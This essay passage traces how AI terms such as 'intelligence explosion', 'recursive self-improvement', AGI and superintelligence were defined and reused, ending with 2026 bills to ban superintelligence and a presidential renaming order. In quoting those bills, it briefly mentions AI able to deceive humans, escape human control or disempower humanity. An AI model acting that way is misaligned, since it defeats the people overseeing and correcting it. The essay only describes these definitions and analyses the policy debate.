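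LessWrong's page on the Singularity links to separate pages on the intelligence explosion, the event horizon thesis and the two kinds of takeoff, so people can link to the sense they mean. But it still uses Yudkowsky's summary of Vinge's view, that nobody can predict an agent smarter than themselves, even though Vinge had softened that view during Hanson's 1998 debate.

Arbital was the most ambitious of the later projects. Yudkowsky and a small team started it in the mid-2010s as a site where one idea could have several explanations, for readers with different levels of mathematical knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages on AI alignment. One of them uses "value" to mean whatever the speaker ultimately wants the future to contain. This lets people discuss how to give a machine values without first agreeing on ethics. The approach works for "value" because everyone can fill in their own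 answer, but it would not work for "intelligence explosion", where people need to know what would be growing so quickly.

Arbital never attracted enough writers and readers. The team switched from explanations to a debate platform, but that did not catch on either, and the project was over by early 2018. Skeptics of the 2012 wiki proposal had predicted much the same outcome, although Arbital had a full-time team, unlike most of the wikis they had in mind. LessWrong imported Arbital's pages in 2025.

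Governments then paid for a glossary of their own, in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about thirty countries back, first appeared in January 2025. Its glossary defines AGI as a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all mental tasks. The glossary gives working definitions to help readers follow the report and does not record how other people use the words. That suits a document with a single editorial line, but it doesn't help someone who has read a different definition elsewhere and wants to know which one an author meant.

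### Which terms do people reuse?

Cunningham's post is the closest thing to a test of whether usage has settled. His chart has a row for each term and a column for each publication, ordered by date from I. J. Good's 1965 paper to a June 2026 newsletter. A diamond marks the publication that introduced a term, and circles mark later ones that adopted it.

Most terms have a diamond and no circles, which means someone coined them and nobody else on the list took them up. One example is "PASTA", Holden Karnofsky's 2021 name for AI that can do all the work needed to speed up science. The exceptions are "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth" and a few recent terms for automated AI research.

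Cunningham gives no rule for choosing his 28 publications, and a different selection might show a different pattern. Twelve of the 28 date from 2025 or 2026, which makes new terms look less successful than they may turn out to be. Ajeya Cotra proposed "adequacy", "parity" and "supremacy" as milestones in April 2026, so other writers had about two months to adopt them before Cunningham published.

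The dates of coinage also depend on which works the list includes. The earliest entry for "recursive self-improvement" is a 2007 chapter by Yudkowsky, but he had already used the phrase when he sent More his glossary entries in December 2001. The earliest entry for "the Singularity" is Vinge's 1993 essay, published ten years after his *Omni* column. Cunningham allows for this by saying he marks the coinage of terms only in the sense his post uses them.

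Some of the reuse does not show that a term has spread, because writers were repeating their own words. "ASARA", short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation, appears in two reports from 2025 that Davidson helped write. "Superhuman AI researcher" also appears in two reports, both by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

The meanings also changed. In the first report, an ASARA can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In the second, it can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the thinking. A system could easily meet the first description and fall far short of the second. Both reports count as using the same term in Cunningham's chart, which records whether people share a word.

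The chart can't show why a term caught on. None of the 28 publications is a glossary or a wiki, and an author who learned a phrase from LessWrong's wiki would get the same circle as one who learned it from Bostrom's book. Finding out whether reference pages matter would require comparing how people used a word before and after a page about it appeared, or comparing people who had read the page with people who had not. LessWrong's wiki cannot have established "intelligence explosion" and "Singularity", because both were in circulation long before it existed, though it may have helped to keep them in use.

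### Is recursive self-improvement already happening?

In his 2007 chapter, Yudkowsky described an AI that understands and modifies itself. By 2026, people mostly used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems helping to build the next system instead. That June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic defined it as an AI capable of designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that this had not happened yet.

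In his newsletter the same month, Clark distinguished two senses, which Cunningham quotes. In the "maximalist" sense, an AI is smart enough to design its successor by itself. In the "prosaic" sense, AI produces "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs".

The important word in Clark's prosaic sense is "compounding". Suppose a laboratory used to need twelve months for a certain amount of progress and now needs six because its staff use AI. If the next step of the same size also takes six months, the laboratory is faster than it was, but the gain is not compounding. If that step takes four months and the one after it takes less than three, the prosaic sense fits, even if people still choose every experiment. The maximalist sense fits only when the AI can do the whole job alone. It doesn't imply the prosaic sense, since an AI might design its successor alone but take longer than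 the human team did.

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. One reader could fairly call this early evidence of recursive self-improvement in the prosaic sense, while another who had the maximalist sense in mind could just as fairly say that it hadn't begun. Even in the prosaic sense, one doubling doesn't show that the gains will compound. Much of the two readers' disagreement would be about what the term means, and they could still agree on every figure in METR's estimate.

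Clark drew a good distinction in two sentences, but he did so a quarter of a century after Yudkowsky had defined the idea for More's list, and after the phrase had become common in the industry. The early definition evidently did not prevent the later ambiguity, because the technology turned out to work differently from what Yudkowsky had imagined. In 2001 he was thinking of one program rewriting its own source code, so he had no reason to provide a separate word for a company whose engineers and AI systems improve the next model together.

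### A score for general intelligence

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make a different term, AGI, measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a psychological theory of human ability, they scored AI on ten broad components, including mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored almost nothing for storing long-term memories.

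This is much more definite than "human-level AI", and it shows where a system is weak. The equal weights are harder to defend. A system with full marks in nine components and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, but it could not learn a new job over several months, because it would forget each day's work. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that a high total could hide a serious gap. Legg and Hutter's universal measure had a related problem because the choice of weights could determine which of two agents scored higher.

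A second objection is that the ten components come from studies of people. People who do well on reasoning tests can usually cope with unfamiliar problems at work, so a test for people only has to sample a few abilities. But an AI company can train a system on each kind of test separately. Legg and Hutter had distrusted IQ tests for machines on similar grounds. Wang would also object that most of the score measures what a system can do now, not how fast it is improving.

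The score has not replaced looser definitions. Lawmakers have continued to write their own, and they need wording that a court can apply.

### When a definition can send someone to prison

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

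On the Extropians list, an author whose definition proved too broad could correct it in the next email, as Vinge did with "unknowable". A legislator can't correct a legal definition that way once somebody has been charged under it. Companies would also have a financial reason to look for a reading that excluded their own systems.

Sanders and Casar changed their bill's wording within weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

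The difference between "match" and "exceed" is large. A Senate bill from 2025, which BillTrack50 summarises, defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The first summary's definition of superintelligence is therefore roughly this bill's definition of AGI. Bostrom's definition is stricter than both because it requires a mind far beyond the best humans. A third bill, also from 2025, adds conditions. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate for long periods without supervision, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control.

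President Donald Trump gave "Super Intelligence" yet another meaning on 29 September 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to use it, or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

The next table applies five definitions to two systems. The first system recommends films. The second does most mental work as well as a person but no better, works under close supervision, and cannot modify itself or overthrow anyone.

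| Definition of superintelligence | Film recommender | Equal of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book (2014) | No | No |
| S. 2938 (2025) | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar's first summary | No | Yes |
| Their description on 23 September | No | No |
| Trump's order | Yes | Yes |

Besides superintelligence itself, Sanders and Casar's bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason quotes the first on the list, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

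Del Schlangen, who wrote the Reason article, objected that this would outlaw AI already in use. People might dispute whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualification. The sponsors had said in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, leading companies already have systems the bill would ban.

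The objection is serious because the bill forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. It isn't conclusive, because a court could decide that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, and a press release is not part of the bill. But developers wouldn't know until a court ruled. The sponsors may also want to stop some existing systems, in which case the breadth is intended and the dispute is about policy.

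Clark's two senses help explain the trouble. "Automate" can fit the maximalist sense, and "greatly accelerate" fits something close to the prosaic one, though it doesn't require the gains to compound. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once but doesn't define it. In November Casar called for a narrower law against it, and when an interviewer asked how that would work, he pointed to the existing bill. A narrow law would have to choose between the two senses. If it banned only the maximalist kind, companies could speed up enormously as long as a person remained involved, while a ban on the prosaic kind might cover ordinary programming tools.

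The pause has a much simpler trigger. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that it applies to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can estimate this figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it without a theory of intelligence. But the figure measures how much computing went into a system, not what the system can do. If better methods let someone train an equally capable system with a tenth of the computing, that system could fall below the threshold.

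### Can anyone order people to change a word?

Trump explained his preference to the United Nations a week before he signed the order. He thought "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake", and he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Casar replied the next day that superintelligence could kill countless people, but that Trump "says he wants to encourage it."

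Trump and Casar used "superintelligence" for different things. Trump meant AI in general, and Common Dreams thought he didn't know the word had a specific meaning. Casar meant machines beyond human ability. Trump was promising to encourage AI and Casar was warning against one extreme form of it, so a person could agree with both. They still disagreed, because Trump also opposed any attempt to slow AI down and Casar wanted to pause the most advanced systems. But Casar's sentence made it sound as though Trump had endorsed what the bill would ban.

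The order changed the term but not the law. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* notes that the order does not apply to existing regulations or contracts and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards.

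*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have mostly obeyed, but not consistently. A State Department page about supply chains describes a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence", but half of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

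A president can therefore change the wording on letterheads within weeks, which no wiki has done. He has had less success changing what people mean by the words. Lieu, for example, accepted the word "superintelligence" but kept using it in its older sense.

That older sense is also the best evidence that an influential definition can last. In 1998 Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In December 2026 Guy Zidkia, who runs an AI company, described it to Giella as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Apart from synonyms, the definition had changed little in 28 years, despite a change of technology and a presidential order.

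It is less clear how it reached Zidkia. He might have read it in Bostrom's book or on a reference page that copied from the book, as the AI Impacts glossary did, or he might have heard it from a colleague. A book may supply a definition that a reference page then makes easy to find. But an influential book can also make a word less stable. Kurzweil's bestseller spread a sense of "Singularity" that many people on SL4 did not share.

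Two people who use numerical thresholds, such as Nordhaus's 20% and Davidson's 30%, can quickly discover that they disagree about a number. Zidkia and Bostrom, by contrast, could agree about superintelligence indefinitely without finding out whether they meant the same thing by "smarter". However, neither threshold has become a common standard, and a threshold may measure something other than what people care about.
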